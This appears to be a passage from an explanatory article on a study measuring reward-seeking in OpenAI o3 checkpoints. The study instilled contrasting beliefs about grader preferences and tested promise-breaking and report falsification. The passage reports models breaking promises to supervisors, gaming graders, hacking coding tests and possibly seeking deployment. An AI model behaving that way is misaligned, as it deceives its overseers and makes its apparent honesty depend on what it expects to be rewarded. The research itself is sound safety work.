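The three checks look for errors in a reward, but they can't show why a model produces the outputs that earn it. A capable model may form a belief about what its grader will reward and act on that belief. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. The CoastRunners boat was not a reward-seeker by this definition because it had no concept of a grader. An earlier post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, reported no known cases of reward-seekers.

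A reward-seeker and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically while the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users who prefer loops. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

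(rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate when users want them and the grader doesn't)

Documents about the grader alone wouldn't be enough, because the model might infer that users share the grader's taste and write comprehensions to please the users.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average preference for the grader over each of the others grew during training, while preferences among the other three changed comparatively little.

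They then replaced coding style with honesty. The documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or use the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
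|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also examined two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests. On the list-comprehension measure, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version trained to hack, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

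The change in the gap between checkpoints is better evidence than its size at any one checkpoint, because more persuasive documents about the grader would raise the gap at every checkpoint. To validate the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four evaluations. The main result also comes from one training run, and the method needed so much adjustment that a small gap in a new model might only mean that the documents hadn't worked.

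Repairing one scorer still helps against such a model, because training stops rewarding the exploit. But the late checkpoint in the table broke its promises 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and 87% of the time under the opposite belief, so its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. A repair that changes this belief for one kind of task may leave the model free to deceive wherever it expects a different grader or none. The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), suggests that training against misbehaviour may change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward. The researchers haven't shown this directly, though their paper cites earlier alignment training that generalised worse when a model was more aware of its graders.

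The three checks would not detect reward-seeking after a successful repair. R_train, R_human and R* could agree on every training output, because a reward-seeker gives the right answers when they are rewarded. Reward-seeking therefore belongs with the policy problems that Casper and colleagues described, in which a model learns the wrong goal from correct rewards, and not with the three ways a reward can be wrong.

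The larger gaps in Redwood's models suggest that rewarding exploits teaches a model to follow the grader more generally, which is a reason to repair faulty scorers early. However, these models were compared with the original models, not with models given similar training on sound tests, so some of the increase in the gaps could come from reinforcement learning itself.

Other remedies would have to act on the model's motives. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes making models less intent on appearing successful and more willing to admit defeat, but doesn't test this. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a model might care about having its individual actions reinforced or being deployed, rather than about reward. A test built around the grader's preferences could miss a model that mainly wants to be deployed. For ordinary reward-seeking, a developer can measure the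 gap before and after repairing a scorer. If the model's behaviour improves on the repaired task but the gap stays large, the model has probably learned what the new scorer rewards without becoming less inclined to follow graders.
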